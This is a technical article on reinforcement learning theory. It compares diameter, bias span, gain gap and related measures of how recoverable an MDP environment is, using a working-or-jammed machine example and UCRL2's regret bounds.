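# Diameter and bias span as measures of how recoverable an environment is

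## What it means for an environment to be recoverable

An environment is recoverable to the degree that an agent can undo the effects of a bad move. This matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, because trial and error inevitably involves bad moves. A robot that nudges a cup the wrong way can nudge it back, but if it pushes the cup off the table, it may be unable to reach it again. After a bad move, we want to know how much the agent has lost and whether it can regain it.

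Theorists have seldom studied recoverability under that name, but they have measured something close to it for years. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has remarked that most regret bounds, which are mathematical guarantees on how much reward a learning agent will forgo, contain a parameter for how bad a mistake can be. This parameter can be the diameter (the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect), the bias span (the most reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state) or the mixing time (how long the starting state continues to matter). Kosoy objects that the worst possible mistake then determines the guarantee for the whole environment. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proposed the diameter in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. They explained that such a parameter is needed because a learner that tries inferior actions may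 land in a "bad part" of the environment and need time to get out. A parameter that makes a proof work does not necessarily measure recoverability in the everyday sense, which conflates several ideas.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s'|s,a) that the next state will be s'. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past.

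A small MDP illustrates most of what follows. A machine is either Working or Jammed. While it is Working, the agent can handle it carefully or recklessly. Both actions give an immediate reward of 1, but the careful action keeps the machine Working and the reckless action jams it. While the machine is Jammed, the agent tries to repair it and receives a reward of 0 per step. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, which is 0.1 unless stated otherwise. The reckless action is therefore worse only because of the reward lost during repair.

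A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its gain is the long-run average reward per step:

ρ(s) = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T → ∞, starting from state s.

The optimal gain, ρ\*, is the highest gain any agent can achieve. An agent that starts with a Working machine and is always careful has a gain of 1. So does an agent that starts with a Jammed machine, repairs it and is careful from then on, however long the repair takes, because a finite delay does not change an average over an infinite future.

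They differ in bias. The bias h(s) of a policy is the total reward gained or lost, relative to the gain, because of the state the agent starts in. Jaksch and colleagues describe it as the expected advantage in total reward of starting in s over starting from the policy's own long-run distribution of states. The bias of an optimal policy, h\*, and the optimal gain satisfy the optimality equation, which holds in this form when ρ\* is the same from every state:

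ρ\* + h\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) h\*(s') ]

On the right stands the reward now plus the expected standing of the next state. Any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal, a textbook result that Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, restate with the conditions it needs. For the machine there are two lines to write down:

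Working: ρ\* + h\*(W) = max{ 1 + h\*(W), 1 + h\*(J) }

Jammed: ρ\* + h\*(J) = p·h\*(W) + (1 − p)·h\*(J)

The first term in the maximum is for the careful action and the second is for the reckless one. The first term is larger because Working is the better state, so h\*(W) cancels and ρ\* = 1. The second equation then determines how far the bias of Jammed is below that of Working. Only this difference matters, because adding the same constant to both biases leaves both equations true.

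An agent's regret over T steps is Tρ\*, the reward from earning the optimal gain at every step, minus the reward it collected. For the machine, regret is the number of steps spent in Jammed. Some authors instead compare the agent's reward with what an optimal policy would have earned under the same random outcomes. Sayedana and colleagues proved that the difference between the two versions grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so a bound of that order on one also holds for the other.

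### What resets and short horizons hide

Most reinforcement learning experiments are episodic, unlike this endless run. The agent acts for a while, then the experimenter or the simulator puts everything back at the start. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, typically a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. If a person stepped in only every few hours or days, resets would come every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. According to the paper, the episodic setting "hides the costs of assuming oracle resets".

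The machine example shows how resets can hide whether an environment is recoverable. Suppose the agent jams the machine on the first step of a ten-step episode. It loses 9 units of reward if repair is impossible (p = 0), 8.96 on average if repair succeeds with probability 0.001 per step, and about 6.1 if p = 0.1. Over ten steps, a permanent jam looks almost the same as one with a very slow recovery, and neither looks much worse than an ordinary jam. Resets also limit the damage from exploration. With p = 0, an agent that tries the reckless action 1 percent of the time has roughly a 37 percent chance of getting through a 100-step episode without a jam, and any jam ends when the next episode begins. Without resets, the agent has less than a 1 percent chance of still having a Working machine after 500 steps.

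Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested what happens without resets. They built eight simulated manipulation environments, each with a parameter that makes errors harder to recover from while leaving the goal achievable. In one of them, a robot arm moves objects around a table, and the parameter sets how close the goals are to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended beyond recovery rose from 0.10 to 0.95 as the goals moved closer to the edge. For episodic agents, which get resets, it stayed at zero. To check whether the task had just become harder, they put a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended stuck. Part of the contrast with the episodic agents is built in, because a reset itself rescues the agent. For the same reason, someone who watched only those agents would have seen no sign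 of the hazard. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also indicates that resets keep agents near the initial and goal states, away from many of the states where a mistake would show.

Discounting has a similar effect without a reset. Many methods multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so in effect only a finite number of steps matters. With γ = 0.9, jamming the machine for good reduces discounted reward by 9 units, while a jam that clears with probability 0.001 per step reduces it by 8.9.

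Some performance measures do not register a permanent loss. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, study two kinds of regret. One of them, the γ-regret, compares the agent's reward at each step with the best discounted value, scaled to a per-step rate, available from the agent's current state. They explain that an algorithm can keep its γ-regret growing more slowly than T without any assumption about the structure of the environment. Suppose the machine has p = 0 and the agent jams it on the first step. The agent earns 1 on that step, which is the most possible, and 0 on every later step, which is also the most possible from a machine that is Jammed for ever. Its γ-regret is therefore exactly zero, although its ordinary regret, measured against the gain of 1 available at the start, is T − 1. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016),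 in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, warn that asymptotic optimality, a different performance measure, has the same problem, because once an agent has fallen into a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal.

The average-reward setting, with no resets and no discounting, is the natural one for studying recoverability because a permanent loss reduces reward at every later step, while a temporary loss adds up to a finite amount. However, Bartlett and Tewari point out in *REGAL* that regret guarantees are impossible in this setting for MDPs in general, because the agent may end up in a state from which it cannot reach the rewarding ones. A theorem therefore has to assume that some recovery is possible, and MDP theory classifies environments by how much recovery they allow.

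### Classes of environment

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps returning to every state | The machine, if even careful handling jams it one time in a hundred |
| Unichain | Every policy has a single set of states in which it ends up, wherever it starts | The machine as first described: a careful agent always ends up in Working |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | Two rooms with an open door between them |
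| Weakly communicating | Communicating, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good | The machine with an extra state, Boxed, that ends at the first action and never comes back |
| Multichain | Not weakly communicating | The machine with p = 0 |

Every ergodic MDP is unichain, and every unichain MDP is weakly communicating. Communicating MDPs are also weakly communicating, but they need not be unichain. In the two rooms, for example, the policy "stay where you are" keeps the agent in whichever room it starts in, which violates the unichain condition. Any environment where the agent may settle in either of two places under the same policy fails this condition, however easy it is to move between them. According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Bather introduced communicating MDPs in 1973 and Platzman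 introduced weakly communicating ones in 1977.

Papers use some of these terms differently. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses "multichain" for the widest class, which contains all the others, while *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) uses it, as the table does, only for MDPs that are not weakly communicating. "Ergodic" is more confusing. Sharma and colleagues formally require a reversible MDP to be ergodic, but their informal description, that the agent can reverse any transition, requires only that some policy lead back. Ergodicity as defined in the table requires every policy to do so. The original machine fails that test because a careful agent never jams it, but this does not make the machine less recoverable.

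For recoverability, the important distinction is between weakly communicating and multichain environments, and *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) describes it in these terms. In a weakly communicating environment, a policy can always recover from a poor decision, whereas in a multichain environment an agent may commit itself to a worse long-run regime with no way back. For example, a robot might descend a slope too steep to climb, or take a risky route and damage its own parts.

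The mathematics changes at the same line. In a weakly communicating MDP the optimal gain is the same from every state. In a multichain MDP it may depend on the state, and a second equation has to come before the familiar one:

ρ\*(s) = max over a of Σ p(s'|s,a) ρ\*(s')

Only the actions that attain this maximum enter the optimality equation, where rewards and biases determine the choice among them. With p = 0, the careful action leads to a state with a gain of 1 and the reckless action to a state with a gain of 0, so the first equation excludes the reckless action as a permanent mistake, regardless of its reward. With p = 0.1, both actions lead to states with a gain of 1, so the first equation excludes neither, and the optimality equation accounts for the reward lost in a jam.

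The line between communicating environments and the rest is sharp, perhaps too sharp to be of much practical use by itself, because it shows only whether the agent can get back, not how long that takes or how much reward is lost on the way. If p is one in a billion, the machine is communicating again, but an agent that jams it and then works on it for a million steps has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it run. Kosoy calls such a state a quasi-trap, a state that the agent can leave, but so slowly that it acts as a trap over the time that matters.

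### Three meanings of "recoverable"

In one sense, an environment is recoverable if the agent can return to the same state. Shaik and Venkataraman use a version of this, counting a state as recoverable if the system can get back to the set of starting states. To check, they save the simulator's state, search for a route back, and then restore it. A failed search doesn't prove that a state is unrecoverable, because the search can miss a route that exists. The diameter fits this sense of recoverability because it concerns travel between states and doesn't depend on rewards.

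Requiring that the agent be able to return to the same state is strict, because an environment can fail this test even when no damage has been done. If the reckless action permanently replaced the machine with another model that gave the same reward, instead of jamming it, the agent could never restore the old state but would have lost nothing. The result also depends on how finely the modeller describes the states. If the description includes a count of past jams, a machine that has jammed can never return to its earlier state, even though it runs exactly as before.

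*Can the agent return to the same rate of reward?* The answer depends on the optimal gain from each state. If a move lowers it, the agent has entered a trap, a state from which the best achievable gain is permanently lower than before. If the optimal gain is the same from every state, there are no traps. An agent that can return to its old state can also return to its old rate by carrying on from there. The swapped machine shows that an agent can sometimes return to its old rate without being able to return to its old state. The one-way diameter, which is the longest expected travel time from any state to the best one, measures how long the return takes.

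Leike and colleagues have a formal definition of recoverability that is close to this second meaning. They let the agent follow the worst possible policy up to time t and then switch to the optimal one, and they compare its prospects with those of an agent that acted optimally all along. The environment is recoverable if the gap shrinks to zero as t grows. Because they discount future rewards, whether an environment counts as recoverable also depends on the agent's patience. If values are scaled so that a Working machine is worth 1, then with γ fixed at 0.9 and p = 0.1 a Jammed one is worth 0.47. The gap stays at 0.53 however large t becomes, so the machine counts as unrecoverable even though repair is certain to succeed eventually. If the agent instead looks further and further ahead as time passes, the gap closes and the same machine counts as recoverable. With p = 0 the machine is unrecoverable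 under either kind of discounting. More generally, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable when the horizon grows without limit, but this no longer holds under fixed geometric discounting.

The bias span measures how much reward the agent loses while it recovers, whereas the diameter measures recovery time in steps. A slow recovery can lose little reward. If a Jammed machine gave a reward of 0.99 per step instead of 0, repair would take just as long but would hardly matter. The loss is finite only if the agent can return to its old rate of reward. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to T, and no single number can summarize it. The bias span also describes the environment as a whole, so a better measure for a particular action is the action gap, which is the total reward lost by taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

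Mixing time fits none of the three meanings well because it depends on the policy as well as the environment, and the policy may be bad. An agent that always handles the machine recklessly has a short mixing time, because it soon has the same high chance of facing a Jammed machine whatever the starting state.

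## Checking whether any mistake is permanent

The optimal gain must be the same from every state for the bias span to measure the reward lost by starting in a bad one, so this needs checking first. For example, if the machine's repair never succeeds (p = 0), the optimal gain is 1 from Working and 0 from Jammed, the largest difference possible, yet the bias span is 0.

This happens because the bias of a state is relative to that state's own gain. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, define the optimal bias as

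h\*(s) = lim [ V\*γ(s) − ρ\*(s)/(1 − γ) ] as γ → 1,

where V\*γ(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect from s, and ρ\*(s)/(1 − γ) is the discounted reward from earning the gain of s at every step. A Working machine has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) and a gain of 1, so its bias is 0. A machine that is Jammed for ever has a value of 0 and a gain of 0, so its bias is 0 too. Its owner loses nothing compared with the best that anyone could do with a broken machine.

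For any p above 0, the bias span is 1/p, as a later section shows. It is 10 at p = 0.1 and 1,000 at p = 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. But at p = 0, where recovery is impossible, the bias span is 0. Ranking environments by bias span alone would therefore put the irreparable machine level with an environment where every state gives the same reward and so no mistake reduces it.

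### Finding the optimal gain of each state

For a known model, the check is a finite calculation. It rests on the gain equation given earlier, ρ\*(s) = max over a of Σ p(s'|s,a) ρ\*(s'), and on the optimality equation, which now allows a different gain for each state:

ρ\*(s) + h(s) = max over a in A₀(s) of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a) h(s') ]

Here A₀(s) is the set of actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation. Without the restriction to A₀, the careful and reckless actions for the irreparable machine would tie at 1 in the optimality equation, because both give a reward of 1 in Working and both biases are 0. Zurek and Chen (2025) note in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* that every solution of the pair of equations contains the correct gains, although many different biases may go with them.

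Yu and Heidt set out a way to find these gains, using a decomposition of the state space due to Bather:

1. Find every closed group, meaning a set of states that no action leaves and within which the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. Set aside the states from which the agent ends up in a closed group whatever it does.
3. In the states that remain, the agent can stay out of those closed groups if it chooses. Remove every action that might lead out of the remaining states, and repeat from step 1 until no states are left.
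4. For each group, compute the best gain available from staying inside it. This gain is the same throughout the group, so the ordinary optimality equation is enough.
5. Treat each group as a single state where the agent either stays for good and receives the group's gain, or leaves by one of the removed actions. Solve this smaller problem for the highest expected gain.

With p = 0, Jammed is a closed group by itself. Working is not closed because the reckless action leads out of it, but a careful agent can stay there forever, so Working becomes a closed group once that action is removed. An agent in Working does better to stay, so the optimal gain is 1 from Working and 0 from Jammed. If p is above 0, the two states form one closed group at the first pass, and the calculation can stop there. All states then have the same gain, so no mistake is permanent.

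Steps 1 to 3 depend only on which transitions are possible, so the size of p does not matter as long as it is not zero. This makes the result exact, but it requires someone to know whether even a very rare transition can happen. Yu and Heidt's learning algorithm also has to start with the graph of possible transitions, although it needs no transition probabilities and its gain estimates converge to the correct values.

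A more direct method is to compute the best total reward over n steps from each state and divide by n. Zurek and Chen prove that this total stays within a fixed distance of nρ\*(s), so the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That distance can be large, however, so a jam that is slow to repair can easily look permanent when n is small. With p = 0.001, the best expected reward over 100 steps from Jammed is 4.8, which gives an estimated gain of 0.048 when the true gain is 1. After 10,000 steps the estimate is still only 0.90.

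### The gain gap

Once the gains are known, the permanent cost of an action is easy to define. The gain gap of action a in state s is

ρ\*(s) − Σ p(s'|s,a) ρ\*(s').

This gap is the expected reward per step that the agent permanently loses by taking the action, even if it acts optimally afterwards. The gap is zero for the actions in A₀(s) and positive for all others. For the reckless action, it is 1 if p = 0 and 0 for any larger p.

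Over T steps, the loss from an action with a positive gap is the gap times T, plus a bounded remainder. Even a small gap therefore eventually causes more loss than any recoverable mistake. After about 100,000 steps, a gap of 0.01 causes as much loss as one jam that takes 1,000 steps to clear.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, divides actions the same way, using discounted values. Kosoy scales each action's value to a per-step rate, lets γ approach 1, and counts an action as avoiding traps if it maximises the limit. Since (1 − γ)V\*γ(s) tends to ρ\*(s), these are exactly the actions with no gain gap. Kosoy measures the loss from a nonfatal error separately, by how fast the scaled value changes with γ, and describes this quantity as closely related to the bias span. For the machine, it is 1/p when p is above 0 and 0 when p = 0. Like the bias span, it does not detect traps,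 so they must be treated separately.

The gain gap averages over outcomes, which hides some differences. If the reckless action breaks the irreparable machine one time in a hundred, its gap is 0.01, the same as that of an action certain to cut the machine's output by 1 percent forever. Many people would consider the first action much worse, or at least a different kind of problem.

The gain can also fall permanently without the agent making a mistake. Suppose the agent has to switch on a new machine, which is equally likely to work or be useless. The gain is 0.5 beforehand and either 1 or 0 afterwards. Switching on has no gain gap, because the agent had no better option. "There are no traps" can therefore mean that no action has a gain gap or, more strictly, that all states have the same gain. The new machine satisfies only the weaker condition. Kosoy's essay *dimensional regret without resets*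 imposes the stricter one through a "maximal bias span", which can be finite only if all states have the same long-run value. If the environments being considered include the irreparable machine, this quantity is infinite, whereas the ordinary bias span is 0.

### Permanent but harmless

An irreversible move has no gain gap if it leads to a region with an equal or better gain. Examples are the swapped machine described earlier and a one-way door into an equally useful room.

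Sometimes the irreversible move is the best one available. In an example from Yu and Heidt, an agent can keep cycling through three states for a reward of 2/3 per step, or move to a fourth state that gives a reward of 1 per step but from which it cannot return. The optimal gain is 1 from all four states, since an agent still in the cycle can leave later. A rule against irreversible moves would reduce this agent's reward by 1/3 per step.

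The same example shows that temporary losses can be large even without a gain gap. From one of the states, the agent can reach the exit by a short route with a reward of −K or by a longer one with a total reward of 2. Both routes end at a gain of 1, so neither has a gain gap, but the short one leaves the agent K + 2 worse off, and K can be arbitrarily large.

Whether a permanent move is harmless also depends on the rewards. If the agent's task changes, the room behind the one-way door may contain the only useful tool. Yu and Heidt point out that the decomposition into groups does not depend on rewards, so it may suit settings where preferences change over time. Only the gains in steps 4 and 5 then need to be recomputed.

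### Loss over a limited time

The gain gap also jumps at p = 0, from 0 to 1, so it misses quasi-traps. Two other measures change smoothly.

The T-step loss is the difference between the best expected reward over T steps from Working and from Jammed. An agent that starts in Jammed is still there at step k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). It loses 1 unit on each such step, so the total is

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p,

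which tends to T as p goes to 0.

The discounted loss, V\*γ(Working) − V\*γ(Jammed), follows from a one-line equation. Call it L. The agent loses 1 unit now, and with probability 1 − p it faces the same loss again one step later, so L = 1 + γ(1 − p)L. This gives

L = 1/(1 − γ + γp).

| Repair probability p | Gain gap | Bias span | Loss over 100 steps | Discounted loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
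| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 63.4 | 50.3 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1,000 | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| One in a billion | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

These measures make Kosoy's notion of a quasi-trap precise, relative to a horizon. A permanent jam would lose T over T steps, so dividing the T-step loss by T gives the loss as a fraction of a permanent jam's. If this ratio is close to 1, Jammed is a quasi-trap at that horizon. For p = 0.001 the ratio is 0.95 at 100 steps and 0.10 at 10,000 steps, so the same jam is practically a trap in a short task but a moderate setback in a long one. For discounted loss, the ratio is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γp). It equals one half when 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count under discounting, is 1/p + 1, or one step more than the average repair time. The cutoff for calling a state a quasi-trap is a matter of convention.

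Dividing by T works here because a jam removes all of the reward. For milder damage, it is better to check whether the loss still grows in proportion to the horizon. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly doubles the loss when p = 0.001, from 95.2 to 181.4, but leaves it at 10.0 when p = 0.1.

In weakly communicating environments, the bias span limits the discounted loss at every discount factor. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, restate a lemma that puts V\*γ(s) within sp(h\*) of ρ\*/(1 − γ) for every state s. Any two states are therefore at most twice that distance apart:

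sp(V\*γ) ≤ 2 sp(h\*).

For the machine with p = 0.001, this bound limits the discounted loss to 2,000 for every γ, and the true loss never exceeds 1,000. If the formula were applied by mistake to the irreparable machine, it would give a bound of zero, although the actual loss is 100. The bound can therefore be used only after checking that no mistake is permanent.

Measures with a limited horizon can also fail by making a trap look attractive. In an example from the 2024 paper, an agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step for ever, and a gamble, which gives 1 per step until it drops the agent, after N steps on average, into a state that gives 0 for ever. If the chance of the drop is 1/N at each step, then with N = 1,000 and γ = 0.99 the gamble has a discounted value of 91 and the safe action 50, so a discounting agent takes the gamble. It would choose the safe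 action only if 1/(1 − γ) exceeded N + 1. The gamble has a positive gain gap of 0.0005, because each step carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 0.5 per step for ever. The bias span is again 0.

### The transient-time parameter

Zurek and Chen use this example to argue that the bias span cannot capture how hard a multichain environment is to learn. They add a second quantity, the transient-time parameter B. A state is transient under a policy if the agent eventually leaves it for good. B is the longest expected time the agent spends in transient states, over all starting states and all policies that pick a fixed action in each state. In the gambling example, B = N.

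Their results concern a learner with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action the learner asks about. The learner therefore can't get trapped while exploring, a problem that a later section takes up. Finding a policy whose gain is within ε of optimal takes about SA·sp(h\*)/ε² samples in weakly communicating environments and about SA·(B + sp(h\*))/ε² in general ones, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that the B term is unavoidable by constructing environments with a bias span of 0 where any reliable algorithm needs on the order of B/ε² samples for each state and action. In the gambling example, a learner has to sample the gamble about N times before it is likely to see a drop, and until then the gamble looks better than the safe action.

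B does not measure harm, though. For the machine with p above 0, B is 1/p, the time a careful agent takes to get out of Jammed. When p = 0, B falls to 1, because a reckless agent settles in Jammed permanently after a single step. This makes sense for a measure of learning difficulty, since one sample of the reckless action is enough to reveal the jam. B can also be large where no harm is possible. If the one-way door between two equally good rooms opens only once in a thousand attempts, B is at least 1,000.

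Zurek and Chen (2025) criticise B for this last reason and replace it with the gain-dropping time, T, which is the greatest expected number of steps that any policy can spend on actions with a positive gain gap. T is 0 whenever all states have the same gain, so a slow but harmless door no longer counts. It never exceeds B or 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest positive gain gap. The 1/Δ limit holds because the optimal gain starts at 1 or less, never rises in expectation, and falls by at least Δ on average with each gain-dropping action. The gain cannot go below 0, so the expected number of such actions is at most 1/Δ. In the gambling example with N = 1,000, T is 1,000 and 1/Δ is 2,000. For planning in a known multichain model, Zurek and Chen give an algorithm whose loss of gain after n iterations shrinks in proportion to (T + 1)/n.

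Permanent mistakes also cause trouble for methods that improve a policy by small adjustments. Suppose an agent with the irreparable machine is reckless with probability ε at each step. Its gain is 1 if ε = 0 but 0 for any ε > 0, because it eventually jams the machine. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, avoid such jumps in gain by considering only policies that give every action positive probability, and their guarantee compares the learner with the best of those policies. For the irreparable machine, every such policy has a gain of 0, so an agent that jams it on the first step fully meets the guarantee.

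## The diameter, or how long it takes to get back

If an agent can get from every state to every other, no mistake is permanent, but a mistake may still take a long time to undo. The diameter, D, is the travel time in the worst case. Jaksch and colleagues define it as

D = max over pairs s ≠ s' of min over policies π of E[ steps from s to s' under π ].

The minimum is the average time a journey from one state to another takes under the policy that completes it fastest. The maximum is the largest of these times over all journeys. The machine has only two journeys, from Working to Jammed and back. An agent can jam a Working machine in one step by being reckless, and it needs 1/p = 10 attempts on average to repair a Jammed one, so D = 10.

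As p falls towards 0, D grows without limit. At p = 0 it is infinite, while the bias span drops back to 0. In general, D is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating, as *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) notes.

Because the minimum ranges over all policies, D is the travel time of an agent that already knows the way. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, construct an environment where knowing the way makes a great difference. The agent occasionally falls from a good state to the bottom of a ladder of S − 1 states. In each of these, one action leads up a rung and every other action leads back to the bottom. With S = 11 and A = 4, an agent that acts at random needs about 1.4 million steps on average to climb out, but only the 10 steps needed by an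 agent that knows the right actions count towards the diameter.

### Computing the diameter

Nobody can compute D by trying every policy, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, instead solve one problem for each destination. It is a stochastic shortest path problem, in which the agent pays a cost at every step until it reaches a goal and tries to keep the expected total low. If each step costs 1, the total is the travel time. For a destination g, let τ(s) be the shortest expected travel time from s. Then τ(g) = 0, and for every other state

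τ(s) = min over a of [ 1 + Σ p(s'|s,a) τ(s') ].

Solving these equations for one destination gives the travel time from every starting state, and D is the largest of these times over all destinations. One calculation per destination is enough because a single policy is fastest from every starting state, as *Stochastic Shortest Path with Adversarially Changing Costs* (2020) explains.

For the machine, the two problems are:

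Destination Working: τ(J) = 1 + 0.9·τ(J), so τ(J) = 10.

Destination Jammed: τ(W) = min{ 1 + τ(W), 1 }, so τ(W) = 1.

In larger environments, a computer can start with τ = 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. For the repair journey this gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and after 44 rounds 9.90. With p = 0 the value would rise by 1 in every round for ever. Conserva and Rauber use this procedure without proving that it converges, but the 2020 paper cites a 1991 result by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis that covers such problems. Conserva and Rauber estimate that the whole calculation takes about S^3.5·A operations, up to logarithmic factors, if linear programming replaces the repeated updates. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is roughly a hundred billion.

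All this requires knowing the transition probabilities. Tuynman and colleagues use the same split by destination to estimate D from samples, as a later section describes. Zurek and Chen use the split in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* to show that a model estimated from enough samples does not have a much larger diameter than the real environment.

### How UCRL2 learns

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter to analyse UCRL2, a learning algorithm that follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent acts as if the environment were the best one consistent with its data. If that is true, it loses nothing, and if not, it collects data that correct the error. UCRL2 works in episodes, which are the stretches of time between changes of policy, and the environment is not reset between them.

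1. **Estimate.** For each state and action, the agent counts how often it has taken the action (N), and computes the average reward and the share of times that each next state followed.
2. **Build confidence sets.** At step t, a model counts as plausible if each of its mean rewards is within √(7·log(2SAt/δ)/(2N)) of the estimate, and each of its next-state distributions is within √(14·S·log(2At/δ)/N). The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.
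3. **Find the optimistic model.** Among all plausible models and all policies, the agent looks for the combination with the highest gain.
4. **Act.** The agent follows the resulting policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during this episode as in all earlier ones together. Then it returns to the first step.

The third step looks hard because there are infinitely many plausible models. UCRL2 handles it with extended value iteration, which treats the choice of model as part of the choice of action. Starting from u₀ = 0, it computes

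u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of [ r̃(s,a) + max over plausible p of Σ p(s') u_i(s') ],

where r̃(s,a) is the highest plausible reward. The inner maximum has a simple solution. If d is the width of the confidence set, the algorithm adds d/2 to the probability of the most valuable next state and removes the same amount from the least valuable ones. It stops when all states gain nearly the same amount from one round to the next, which means that this amount is close to the optimistic gain.

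Suppose δ = 0.05 and, by step 1,000, the agent has tried to repair the machine 400 times and succeeded 40 times. Its estimate of p is correct, but the confidence set has width 0.89, so extended value iteration raises the repair probability from 0.10 to 0.54. It also raises the reward in Jammed from 0 to 0.32. In the optimistic model, the agent therefore loses (1 − 0.32)/0.54, or about 1.2 units of reward, per jam, when the true loss is 10. Optimism makes an environment look more recoverable than it is until the agent has plenty of data about recovery.

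The doubling rule in the fourth step keeps policy changes rare. Over T steps there are at most about SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) episodes, which for the machine is about 100 in 18 million steps. Frequent changes would be harmful because a new policy may start from a state that suits it badly, and the agent may then need up to D steps to reach a better one.

### Where the diameter enters the guarantee

The regret analysis relies on the fact that, in extended value iteration, the values u_i of any two states differ by at most D as long as the true environment is among the plausible models.

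To see why, suppose that u_i(s'') exceeded u_i(s') by more than D. An agent in s' could first travel to s'' and then do whatever is best from there. The journey takes at most D steps on average, because the optimistic agent can choose the true transition probabilities and may have faster options. The reward per step is at most 1, so the agent misses at most D units of reward on average. So u_i(s') is at least u_i(s'') − D, which contradicts the assumption. The agent can recover from being in a worse state by travelling to a better one, so the difference in value between them is at most the reward it could miss on the way.

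The rest of the proof adds up errors. At each step, the optimistic plan overestimates the value of what comes next by Σ (p̃(s') − p(s'))·u_i(s'), where p̃ is the optimistic distribution and p the true one. Both are within d of the estimate, so they are at most 2d apart. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from every u_i does not change this sum, and we can centre the values so that none is further than D/2 from zero. The overestimate is then at most 2d·D/2 = d·D.

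The width d shrinks like √(S/N), apart from the logarithm. Summing 1/√N over T steps gives at most (√2 + 1)·√(SAT), and the sum is largest when the agent spreads its steps evenly over all states and actions. Multiplying D by √S and by √(SAT) gives D·S·√(AT). With the constants and smaller terms included, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T > 1,

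regret of UCRL2 ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

UCRL2 does not need to know D for this to hold. It only needs the number of states and actions, and a finite diameter.

### What the guarantee amounts to for the machine

For the machine, with D = 10, S = A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 680·√(2T·log(20T)). After a million steps the bound is 3.9 million, but an agent can lose at most 1 unit per step, so its total loss cannot exceed a million. The bound falls below this trivial limit of T only after about 18 million steps. After a billion steps it is 148 million, or 15 percent of T. The theorem guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 2.3 billion steps.

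The actual loss is far smaller. The careful action keeps the machine Working and earns the maximum reward, so no plausible model contains anything better. UCRL2 can lose reward only while the reckless action ties with the careful one, and the tie soon depends on whether it is still consistent with the data that the reckless action never jams the machine. The data rule this out after 7·log(80t) tries, which is about 80 tries at step 1,000 and 150 at step 18 million. The count can double within an episode, so if UCRL2 breaks every tie in favor of the reckless action, it jams the machine about 300 times and loses 10 units each time. By this rough count, it loses about 3,000 units over a period for which the theorem's bound is 18 million.

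The theorem is still correct and useful. It covers every environment with the same S, A and D, including some that are much harder to learn than the machine, and its main content is how the loss grows with each quantity. But the number it gives is not an estimate of the reward lost to mistakes in a particular environment.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound on expected regret that grows only with log T. Its main term is 34²·D²S²A·log(T)/g, where g is the difference in gain between the best policy and the next best. For the machine, the next best policy is to be reckless every time. It earns 1 unit every 11 steps, so g = 10/11 and the main term is about 21 million after a billion steps. This is lower than the earlier 148 million, although the bound now grows with the square of D.

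### What no algorithm can avoid

The upper bound raises the question of whether a cleverer algorithm could escape the dependence on D. Jaksch and colleagues show that none can escape it entirely. For any algorithm, and any S and A of at least 10, D ≥ 20·log_A S and T ≥ DSA, some environment with those parameters forces an expected regret of at least

0.015·√(DSAT).

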